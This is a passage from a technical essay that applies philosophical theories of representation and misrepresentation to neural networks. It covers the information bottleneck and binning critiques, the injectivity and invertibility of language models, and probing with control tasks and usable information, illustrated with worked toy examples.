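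Dretske later added functions to the theory. Metapsychology's *Varieties of Meaning*, a review of a book by Millikan, summarises Dretske's proposal as the claim that natural signs become representations when their function is to carry natural information. Something can have a function and fail to perform it, as a stopped heart does, so the theory now allows a detector to be wrong. But in the pond, the firing of the frog's cells is evidence of both small dark things and food, which leaves open which information the cells have the function of carrying. Millikan also objects that the mechanisms that produce representations don't have the purpose of producing natural signs, although they do produce them when they perform their functions in the normal way.

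Karen Neander's theory concentrates on the producer of the signal, here the frog's visual system. A signal represents whatever its producer has the function of responding to. Natural selection preserved this system because it responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped frogs to eat, so that is what its firing represents. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so the detector does not misrepresent it. The detector would misrepresent if a damaged cell fired when nothing of the kind was there. The theory fits the way physiologists explain frog vision, by finding which properties make the cells fire. Critics can reply that the theory leaves out why the response was worth having.

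Millikan makes that reason central. Her theory focuses on the consumer, the system that uses the signal. According to *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery*, the producer of a descriptive representation has the function of making a sign that matches some state of affairs, so that the consumer can do its own job when that state of affairs holds. Snapping helps the frog only if there is something to eat, so the firing represents food, and firing at a pellet is an error. Errors can even be more common than correct signals. Shea and colleagues give the example of a vervet call that sends other monkeys into the trees. It means "Snake!" because that response has helped when snakes were present, even if most of the calls were false alarms. A drawback of this view is that it gives the frog a representation of food although nothing in its visual system can tell food from a pellet.

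In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea combines correlation and use. Evolution, learning or a similar process stabilises a system's tasks, and an internal state represents the condition whose correlation with that state explains how the system performs them. The firing of the frog's detector correlates with both small dark things and food, but the correlation with food explains more directly why snapping feeds the frog. On this account, the firing represents food, and firing at a pellet is an error. Unlike Millikan's theory, Shea's requires the correlation to exist, so a signal with no statistical link to food could not represent it in this way.

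Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao had earlier distinguished two kinds of content that a signal can have at once, one based on correlation and the other on use. A signal's informational content is the list of each state's probability given that signal. Its functional content lists how much each state contributes to keeping the signal in use. A signal has functional content only at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains. Functional content is calculated against a baseline, which is what the sender and receiver would each earn if the receiver ignored all signals and did whatever was best on average. A state contributes only if the signal occurs in it and both sides then earn more than their baselines.

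An example with invented numbers shows how informational and functional content differ. Suppose that out of every 100 moments there is a fly in 9, a pellet in 1 and neither in 90. The frog gains 1 by snapping at a fly and loses 0.2 by any other snap. Without the detector, the frog does best never to snap, so the baseline is 0. The informational content of the firing is a 0.9 probability of a fly and a 0.1 probability of a pellet, and no single firing can make that false. The functional content is entirely "fly", because snapping at a pellet leaves the frog below the baseline, so the firing is false when a pellet causes it.

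The calculation doesn't settle the dispute between Neander and Millikan, because its result depends on which states we list. If we treat "small, dark, moving thing" as a single state, the frog earns 0.88 on average by snapping in that state, well above the baseline. That state then becomes the functional content, and the pellet causes no error.

### A hidden unit with one mistake

Unit d never gives the rest of the three-bit network a false signal, so these theories differ little in that case. A smaller network can serve as an analogue of the frog. It has two input bits, a and b, and one hidden unit, u, which is either on or off and is copied to the output. The task is to answer "yes" if a and b differ. A single unit of this kind can't compute that, but both bits are 1 in only 1% of the training examples, and the other three combinations make up 33% each. Training therefore produces a unit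 that is on whenever at least one bit is 1, and the network is right 99% of the time.

| Theory | What "u is on" stands for | When both bits are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare correlation | Whatever turns u on | True |
| Dretske (1981) | At least one bit is 1 | True |
| Neander | At least one bit is 1 | True |
| Millikan | The bits differ | False |
| Shea (2018) | The bits differ | False |

When u is on, the probability that the bits differ is 66/67, or about 98.5%. This is too low for Dretske's original theory, which requires certainty, but it is enough for Shea's, because the correlation explains why the network usually succeeds. In Millikan's theory, the output layer is the consumer, and when u is on, it does its job only if "yes" is the right answer.

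Neander's row is the most open to dispute. The weights make u respond to each bit being 1, just as the frog's cells respond to small dark things. But somebody could argue that training favoured u's response when the bits differ, and that its response when both are 1 is a by-product that training always penalised. Then u's function would be to respond to a difference, and it would be wrong about the rare case. On the table's reading, u can hardly ever be wrong, because a network with fixed weights has no damaged cells, and u is on without its normal cause only if somebody interferes, for example by steering it.

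None of the entries in the table is an output reading. In Millikan's theory, what happens after u determines what u means, but that meaning is still a fact about the input. So the fact that a consumer fixes a representation's content is no reason to say that the representation stands for the output. In these theories, a representation relates to the output through its directive content, which for u would be "answer yes".

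A directive also differs from a prediction, and output semantics can take either form. Suppose an engineer cuts the connection between u and the output, so that the network always answers "no". If u is a prediction that the network will answer "yes", it is false whenever u is on. If u is a command to answer "yes", it isn't false, and the fault lies in the later part of the network, which failed to carry it out.

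Applying the theories to a deep network requires further choices. The activity of a unit in the tenth layer depends on the ninth layer, on the pixels and on the scene in front of the camera. The unit could be responding to any of them, which is Eliasmith's problem of the photons and the ancestors again. The consumer could be the eleventh layer or the whole rest of the network. The frog's snap brings its own reward, but a hidden layer has no separate reward, since training adjusts it only to reduce the final loss. So a consumer theory has to work backwards from the network's task to each layer's contribution, and there may be several equally good ways to divide the credit among the layers.

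### Errors that look like extra meanings

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between John and Steve, applies this debate to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Suppose a network's feature for horses becomes active when the input shows a cow at night. An investigator who looks only for correlations will conclude that the feature has two meanings, "horse" and "cow at night". John points out that the feature may mean only "horse" and sometimes be wrong. The same inputs would activate it in either case.

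Steve presents the philosophers' answer that a feature represents what it has the function of representing, even when it malfunctions. John concludes that researchers would have to study what training selected the feature for, as well as what it does in the finished network. He claims only that this theory deals with error, which correlational methods do not, and not that it is the right theory. The theory would also make interpretability harder, because someone who has only a model's final weights can't examine the selection that produced them.

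Steve raises the problem of whose standard determines whether a network is wrong. When an image classifier calls a raccoon a cat, people say it is wrong because they want it to recognise cats, but philosophers want a system that can be wrong by its own standards. If a language model writes that the earth is flat, it may be predicting the next token well, which is what training rewarded. On a theory based on selection, a feature active at that point might correctly represent that a claim about a flat earth is likely to come next. The training objective would then determine both whether a feature is in error and whether its content concerns the world or the text.

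A commenter on the dialogue rejects functions and proposes that we look at predictions instead. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse will expect to see a horse when a torch lights it up, and that expectation is wrong. If they had expected either brown fur or black and white spots, with equal probability, then "horse or cow at night" might be the right description of what they had in mind. Researchers can test this proposal on a finished network by checking what the rest of the network does when the feature is active. But we still need to know what the predictions are about before we can call them wrong. That is easier for a model's output, whose meaning people have already agreed on, than for a prediction that exists only in its hidden layers.

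### Representation as efficient compression

The theories discussed so far that allow for error all add something to information theory, usually a function. Martínez (2018), in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, thinks that philosophers have used too little of information theory itself. They have borrowed its measures of how much information a signal carries about a state but ignored its main results, which concern how faithfully a message can pass through a channel of limited capacity.

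A channel's rate is the number of bits it can carry per use. Distortion is how much the output message differs from the input, which Martínez measures as the proportion of wrong bits. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate at which a given average distortion is possible. When the message is the result of a fair coin toss, the lowest possible distortion falls smoothly from 0.5 to 0 as the rate rises from 0 to 1 bit, and there is no obvious rate at which to stop.

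Martínez then considers a world with ten properties in two groups of five, which could be the properties of two kinds of predator. In each group, one property is present half the time, and each of the other four matches it 95% of the time. An exact description of all ten takes about 4.3 bits on average, but two bits, one for each group, are enough to get about 96% of the properties right. The encoder uses each bit to record whether most of the group's properties are present, and the decoder then marks all five as present or all five as absent. The remaining 2.3 bits would correct only the last 4%. Martínez uses the term "sweet spot" for a point after which extra bits suddenly become much less useful.

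In this account, a signal is a representation if the rate-distortion curve of its system has a sweet spot and the signal belongs to a way of encoding and decoding that comes close to that spot. Martínez uses these two conditions to explain why philosophers hesitate to find representations in very simple mechanisms. If the encoder used only one of the four matching properties in each group, the system would make more errors than necessary with two bits, so it would not be close to the sweet spot. If the receiver had one fixed response and needed information about only one property, the problem would reduce to the coin example, which has no sweet spot.

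This account treats error as distortion, which comes in degrees. If three of a group's five properties are present, the decoder fills in all five, as if a typical predator were there, and gets two wrong. Which mistakes count depends on the distortion measure, which reflects what matters to the system's later processing, and not on the probabilities alone. Martínez argues that Shannon's theory of information is the only one we need, but he accepts that functions of the kind Millikan describes belong in a complete theory of representation.

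For a hidden layer, the statistics of the inputs would supply the structure of the source, and how later layers use the signal would supply the distortion measure. Whether a layer's activity counts as a representation would therefore depend on both ends of the network. Neither unit u nor d would count, because when only a single yes-or-no answer matters, the curve is as smooth as the coin's. The question of whether they represent inputs or outputs would then not arise. A network that reconstructs whole images has to get much more right than a single answer, so its hidden layers are better candidates for representations.

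A good code can take a lot of computation to produce, which the 2018 conditions ignore. Martínez (2025) takes this into account in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, arguing that representations are geared toward an efficient trade-off between rate, distortion and the computational complexity of the encoders and decoders. This makes the account easier to apply to trained networks, where each layer can do only a limited amount of computation. A layer might keep information in a longer form than necessary because later layers could not decode a shorter one.

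## Measuring how much each layer knows about input and output

In Martínez's account, a distortion measure determines which errors matter, and somebody has to supply it. The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, uses a second variable for this purpose. Let X be a network's input, Y the correct label, and T a representation computed from X. The method looks for the T that minimises

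I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

Each bit that T keeps about the input adds 1 to the total, and each bit it keeps about the label subtracts β. If the three-bit network's task is to tell whether a and b differ, and β is 2, then keeping all three bits gives 3 − 2 = 1. Keeping c and d gives 2 − 2 = 0, and keeping only d gives 1 − 2 = −1, the lowest possible total. The best representation leaves out c because c doesn't affect the label.

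In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed studying networks in the information plane, a graph that shows each layer as a point. The horizontal axis is the layer's information about the input, I(X;T), and the vertical axis is its information about the label, I(T;Y), where the label is the correct answer rather than the network's output. If the three-bit network's task is instead to tell whether at least one of a and b is 1, layer 1 is at (3, 0.81), layer 2 at (2, 0.31) and the output at (1, 0.31). By the data processing inequality, neither number can rise from one layer to the next, so successive points never move right or up.

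The plane seems a good place to look for Clancy's divide. If early layers keep the details of the input and late layers keep only what is relevant to the output, the path should show where the change happens.

### Fitting and compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked the positions of small networks' layers in the plane during training. Each input was 12 bits long, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label was a yes-or-no rule with a little noise, so the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label. The networks had up to seven layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2. Each hidden unit applied the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To count bits, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's activity fell into. They did this for 50 networks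 with different random starting weights.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the next few thousand, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and attributed it to randomness in the training method, which estimates each change to the weights from a small batch of examples. After about 350 epochs, the estimates varied so much between batches that the changes were mostly noise. The weights then drifted randomly among settings that fitted the labels equally well, and most such settings keep little irrelevant detail about the input. They believed this was largely why deep networks do well on new examples instead of overfitting, or only memorising the old ones. But when they trained on just 5% of the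 patterns, compression also removed some of the layers' information about the label.

The analysis treats a whole layer as one variable. Any reversible recoding of a layer leaves its point in the plane unchanged, even if the individual units then respond to different things. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that trying to interpret single neurons in such networks can be meaningless. That conclusion assumes that only a layer's two coordinates matter, which is hard to accept for anyone who wants to know what unit d stands for.

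Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced the compression phase to the activation function. Functions that flatten out at both ends, such as tanh, produced it, while linear functions and functions that flatten out at only one end did not. In the 2018 conference version, they had divided the theory into three claims and found that none holds in general. The claims were that training has the two phases, that compression causes good performance on new examples, and that the randomness of training causes compression. In the 2019 version they added that these claims reflect assumptions made to get a finite value for the mutual information.

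A single tanh unit with two fair input bits shows how bins can produce both phases. Suppose the unit computes tanh(va + 2vb), where a and b are the input bits, and training increases the weight v.

| Weight v | Values for the four inputs | Bits counted with 30 bins | Actual bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 0.762, 0.964, 0.995 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 and three values just below 1 | 0.81 | 2 |

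When v is small, all four values fall into the same bin. As v grows they spread out, and the count rises. Then tanh flattens out and three of them land in the top bin, so the count falls. The unit takes four different values throughout, so its actual information about the input never changes. A ReLU unit with the same weights has the values 0, v, 2v and 3v, which move further apart as v grows. With bins of a fixed width, its count rises to 2 and stays there.

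### Why the true value does not move

In any network without random steps, the mutual information between the input and a layer is either constant or infinite, apart from exceptional cases. The input determines a layer's state, so I(X;T) equals H(T), the entropy of the layer's states. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, H(T) is 12 bits if every input produces a different state. Tanh never gives the same result for two different sums, so two inputs produce the same state only if the weights satisfy some exact equation. Weights drawn at random from the real numbers have probability zero of doing so. This is true even of a layer with one unit, because a real number can take 4,096 different values. Every layer in the experiment by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby should therefore carry 12 bits about the input before, during and after training. A state that identifies the input also carries all the input's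 information about the label, so every layer should be at the same point in the plane, (12, 0.99).

If the input is continuous, like the brightness of a pixel in an ideal image, the value is infinite. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into 2^k equal bins, knowing which bin an evenly distributed number falls in gives us k bits. As the bins shrink, k grows without limit.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement with different bin sizes. The large rises and falls in the curves appeared only with coarse bins. With small bins, the curves settled at 12 bits, the full entropy of the input.

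The three-bit network has no random steps either, yet its layers carry 3, 2 and 1 bits. It is one of the exceptional cases because its weights are round numbers, chosen so that different inputs produce exactly the same state. Unit d computes max(0, a + b − 2q), where q is 1 only when both bits are 1. If we change the weight on a from 1 to 1.01, the unit takes the values 0, 1, 1.01 and 0.01 for the four combinations of a and b. It now carries 2 bits instead of 1, so layer 2, which also contains c, carries all 3. The answers stay the same for a user who reads anything above 0.5 as "yes". Changing the weight to 0.99 gives 1.5 bits, because the sum for a = b = 1 is then slightly negative and ReLU turns it into the same zero as for a = b = 0. The steady fall from 3 bits to 1 seemed to describe how the network discards what it doesn't need, but raising one weight by 1% removes it.

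### Noise and clusters

Goldfeld and colleagues investigated what the binned counts had been measuring. They added a small amount of random noise to every hidden unit, during and after training, so that nearly equal states became hard to tell apart. The mutual information then has a finite value that depends on the weights. Modest noise caused few extra errors in a network for recognising handwritten digits, which made about 50 errors on the validation set with no noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 86 at 0.2. At 0.5, the errors rose to about 2,200.

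In their simplest example, one noisy tanh unit learns to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. The unit's states for the four inputs start at the same place and move apart, and the information about the input rises. Then the three states that share a label come together again, and the information drops as each one merges. Four equally likely, distinguishable states carry 2 bits, and merging three of them reduces this to 0.81 bits.

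Larger networks behaved the same way. When Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the tanh network from the 2017 experiment, information fell as the states of inputs with the same label clustered together. They concluded that the earlier work had measured this clustering, because the real mutual information could not have fallen. They also disputed part of the criticism by Saxe and colleagues, giving an example of compression in units that never flatten out. They were also sceptical of a link between compression and performance. A version of the network trained to keep its weight matrices close to orthonormal showed no lasting compression, yet it classified 98% of new examples correctly, compared with 97% for the original.

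Clustering is a better candidate for a border than the bit counts were. In the digit network, the first two layers barely separated images of different digits, while the third and fourth separated them after a single epoch. But the first two layers are convolutional, so each unit receives only a patch of the image, while the last two layers receive all of it. The engineers' choice of architecture may therefore determine where the change occurs. And a cluster of states for images of a 7 could stand for either "this is a 7" or "the answer will be 7", just as d could stand for either of its descriptions.

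Meanwhile, the bit counts for whole layers of this network hardly changed. Even when Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each unit's activity was positive, they could still tell nearly all of 10,000 images apart. A wide layer has so many units that one bit from each is enough to identify an image.

Even if the mutual information were easy to measure, another difficulty would remain. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, consider tasks in which the input fixes the correct label, as in most image classification. Every layer of an accurate network must then carry almost all the information there is about the label, because the network can work out the label from that layer almost without error. The layers can therefore differ in how much they compress the input but hardly at all in how well they predict the label,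 so the path through the plane is nearly a horizontal line, with no point at which information about the label starts to grow.

Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that a representation can be optimal in this sense without being interesting. For example, T could copy the label with some probability and otherwise be 0, whatever the input. For any such probability, T keeps as many bits about the input as about the label, which is the best possible ratio. All these representations lie on the optimal curve, but none shows how a network might organise its input. The formula with β also can't pick out different points along this curve, because for every β above 1 the optimum is a copy of the label, as it was for the three-bit network. This difficulty didn't arise in the 2017 experiment because its label rule included some noise.

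### Language models and their prompts

The networks in this dispute were small by today's standards, but there is a related result for language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in an idealised model, with probability one, different prompts give different final vectors at the last position, which the model uses to predict the next token. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective. The result holds even though attention mixes many positions into one and normalisation maps many vectors to the same result.

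The theorem applies to transformers that have a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, and in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that tanh and GELU (a rounded version of ReLU) have. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

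The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic because all the model's components are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where a random draw from a continuous distribution lands with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final vectors. With these weights, the last position attends almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly initialised weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. Since there are finitely many prompts, the same holds for all pairs at once.

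After any finite number of training steps, the weights still have zero probability of being in the thin set, because each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic function of the weights. A step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none, except at points that form a set of measure zero. In unit d, a changed weight of exactly 1 is a coincidence that the theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't cover the merging at 0.99, which happens because ReLU has a corner and so isn't real-analytic. Someone could also force a collision, for instance by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same initial vector.

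A proof about real numbers may not hold on a computer, so Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from web pages, encyclopaedia articles, code and other text, and compared the last-position vectors of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any layer. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. These are raw distances, so some of the growth may come from larger activity in later layers. In two smaller models, they then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. The tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but they concentrate on pairs where a collision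 seemed most likely.

### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces a vector that matches the observed one. It then does the same for each later token in turn, using the tokens it has already recovered. At worst it tries the whole vocabulary at each position, but it uses gradients to choose likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. The theorem implies that the final vector at the last position is enough in principle to recover the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues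 leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

The difficulty of recovery depends on the method and the word. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) worked on the last layer of the same model with ten-token prompts. Their method adjusts an artificial token vector until it reproduces the observed state, and only then looks for the nearest real tokens, instead of testing real tokens at every step. A moderate search recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly, and a wider, longer search recovered 97.5%. These searches took between 15 and 28 seconds per token. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token.

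The method most often got common tokens wrong, including "the", "and", "of" and the comma, but had little difficulty with names, technical terms and digits. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the vectors of frequent words lying so close together that a tiny error is enough to pick the wrong one. The state thus identifies the whole prompt, but some of the differences between states are very small. A count of bits gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one if both separate the same prompts.

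Recovering a prompt also doesn't show that the model uses the information. SIPIT needs the model's weights and reruns the model on one guess after another, which the later layers can't do. So part of a hidden state may resemble the idle channel described by Calcott and colleagues, which carries a full bit about an organism's act without affecting that act. Nikolaou and colleagues say that injectivity gives a sound foundation for studying what models represent, because a failure to find something in a state can't be due to missing information. They are right about such failures, but their theorem holds just as well for an untrained model with random weights. If the bits are the same before and after training, we can't use them to learn what training has made any part of the model stand for.

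### From the last layer to the next token

The unembedding turns a language model's final vector into a score for each token, and these scores are then converted into probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to this last stage. The conversion can't be reversed for arbitrary scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the same proof works if at least one setting of the weights gives different probabilities for the two prompts, and the paper describes how to choose an unembedding that makes a different token the most likely one for each prompt. So, with probability one, any two prompts give at least slightly different predictions for the next token. Hu and colleagues note that their extension inherits the original theorem's assumptions,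 including the use of real numbers instead of the finite-precision numbers computers store.

Under these assumptions, each layer, taken across all positions, contains all the information in the prompt, as do the final output probabilities. A layer's information about the prompt therefore equals the prompt's entropy, and its information about a label, or anything else that depends on the prompt, equals the information the prompt provides about it. Both quantities are the same at every layer, so no formula computed from them can locate a border between input and output representations.

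This changes only when the model picks a token. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a single token carries at most 15 bits, whereas a ten-token prompt from the same vocabulary could carry up to 150. The choice is usually random, so some of the token's entropy doesn't come from the prompt. If we again tell reports from commands by comparing bits, every representation in the network is a report and the first command is the token the model has already produced, so the boundary between them falls after the last representation.

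### Rounding and added noise

One reply to this result is that computers store numbers with finite precision. The tanh unit with v = 10 carries 2 bits in exact arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, two of its four values round to exactly 1, which leaves 1.5 bits, and in 32-bit arithmetic three do, which leaves 0.81 bits. So real networks can lose information without added noise, and the layer where they lose it is a real property of the network. But this property changes with the number format, even when the network's answers stay the same.

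For large language models, the evidence so far suggests that rounding matters little. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested versions of several models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, and again found no collisions. This is a weaker test than rounding the activity itself, since a sum of many rounded weights can still take many values. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) round the activity in small image classifiers, which they train with only a few possible values per unit. Later layers receive the rounded values, so the data processing inequality holds for what the researchers measure. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, by contrast, applied their bins only when measuring.

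Adding noise to the network also gives well-defined numbers. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, the information between input and layer is vacuous in a deterministic network, but in a noisy one it is meaningful and depends on the system. It also depends on the amount of noise. Goldfeld and colleagues found that with low noise, the information fell as clusters tightened. With high noise, the states within a cluster were already indistinguishable, so tightening barely changed the information.

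Noise can even create a point where layers go from carrying more information about the input to carrying more about the output. Suppose a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 passes through three units in turn to the output, and each of the four steps flips it 10% of the time.

| Unit | Bits about the input | Bits about the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.32 |
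| Third | 0.20 | 0.53 |

By this count the first unit belongs to the input, the third to the output, and the border is at the second. Yet all three units just copy what they receive. If we remove the noise from the first two steps, the first and second units carry 1 bit about the input and 0.32 about the output, while the third carries 0.53 about each, so the border moves to the third unit. The crossing point shows where the noise enters, and it doesn't require a change in what the units stand for. If we use the correct label instead of the network's own output, there is no crossing, because no unit can carry more information about the label than about the input.

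### Dividing information among units

Another reply is to replace the single number for a layer with a more detailed account. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that several sources carry about a target into parts. With two sources, there are four parts: the information unique to each source, the information found in both (redundancy), and the information available only from the two together (synergy). In the three-bit network, a and b carry their one bit about d only as a pair, so that bit is pure synergy. Ordinary mutual information gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy, so researchers need an additional definition of redundancy to separate them. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which don't always agree.

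Ehrlich and colleagues use the decomposition to measure how many units an observer must see at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. They call this number representational complexity. It is 2 for the bits a and b and 1 for unit d. In networks trained to classify images of digits and everyday objects, representational complexity fell from one hidden layer to the next and also over the course of training. Total information can't reveal this difference between early and late layers. But the number of parts in the decomposition grows very quickly, from 7,579 with five sources to over 7.8 million with six, so larger layers require sampling or grouping units.

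Representational complexity concerns how accessible the label is, as do measures that limit what a reader of the layer can do. A fall in complexity is consistent with a late unit standing for either the input or the output, because as the label becomes available from fewer units, those units become better indicators of both a property of the input and the coming answer. We could apply the decomposition to the question more directly by taking the input and the output as the two sources and unit d as the target. Either source alone determines d, so under any definition that doesn't allow negative parts, d's one bit is entirely redundant, and neither source has unique information about it.

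## Probes: what a limited reader can extract from a layer

Even when every layer carries the same information, a fact can be much easier to extract from one layer than from another. Researchers measure this with probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. Many probes of language models have predicted parts of speech, which often depend on context. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love dogs".

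### Parts of speech and random tags

To train a probe, a researcher runs a trained language model on sentences that linguists have tagged by hand and records the model's vector for each word. The probe predicts each word's tag from that word's vector alone. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make its predictions match the linguists' tags, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. The simplest probe, a linear probe, scores each tag by a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and converts the scores into probabilities.

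In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict part-of-speech tags from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 sentences and 45 tags. A linear probe chose the right tag for 97.2% of words. Researchers had taken results like this as evidence that a model's layers encode grammar, which is a claim about input semantics because a word's part of speech is a property of the text the model has received. But Hewitt and Liang asked whether the probe might have learned the task itself. If a probe can identify a word from its vector, it can memorise that word's usual tag, whether or not the layer encodes grammar.

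Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict these tags from ELMo's representations. ELMo's training would not have taught it random tags, so they attributed any success to the probe. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task.

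| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer made the probe much better at memorising but hardly any better at predicting real tags. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word, which helps a probe guess the tag. When they replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones on top of the same word vectors, a linear probe still reached 96.3%, so accuracy that high is weak evidence that the layers have learned grammar. Researchers still use control tasks, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

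### The sentence as a limit

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a word's tag, T, and its vector, R. A probe's average loss, in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty that really remains, so

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss)

A more accurate probe gives a closer estimate, however complex it is. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from the representation encoding the answer, so Hewitt and Liang had no reason to prefer simple probes.

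The same argument makes the result predictable. Pimentel and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the context on both sides. They assume that BERT never gives two different words in context exactly the same vector, much as Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for prompts in another family of models. Let S be a sentence and R now stand for all the vectors BERT computes from it. R depends only on S, and with unlimited computation anyone could recover S from R. The data processing inequality therefore applies in both directions:

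I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S)

So BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language but none about BERT.

This also undermines the reasoning behind control tasks. A random tag depends only on the word, and the vector identifies the word, so the vector carries all the information about the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that was 74.48% accurate on random tags, although other tests had suggested it was highly selective. The paper questions whether randomness keeps a control task's information out of the representation. Pimentel and colleagues also argue that it is odd to penalise a probe for memorising, since memorising is a large part of knowing a language.

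Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements reveal a problem with this view. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. BERT's vectors must carry at least as much information about parts of speech, because they identify the word. Yet the estimates for BERT were higher in only five languages, and in Turkish the estimate was 0.13 bits lower, out of 3.03. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. The estimates therefore reflect what their probes learned, and they urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously.

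*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers one measure of how easily a probe can extract labels from a layer. It counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so the probe's complexity adds to the total.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the reader into the definition of information. They start with a set V of permitted readers. Each reader f takes an observation x and gives a probability to every possible value y of the thing it is trying to predict. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any permitted reader can reach:

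H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of the average of log₂ 1/f[x](y)

("Inf" is the lowest value that the readers reach or approach.) H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers that don't see x. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The definition requires that a reader be able to ignore x, so usable information is never negative. If V includes every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

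With a restricted V, processing can increase usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting adds no Shannon information but makes the existing information usable to that reader.

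The three-bit network does something similar on a small scale. Let V be the linear readers, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers they see, add a constant k, and turn the result into a probability of "yes":

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = w₁a + w₂b + w₃c + k

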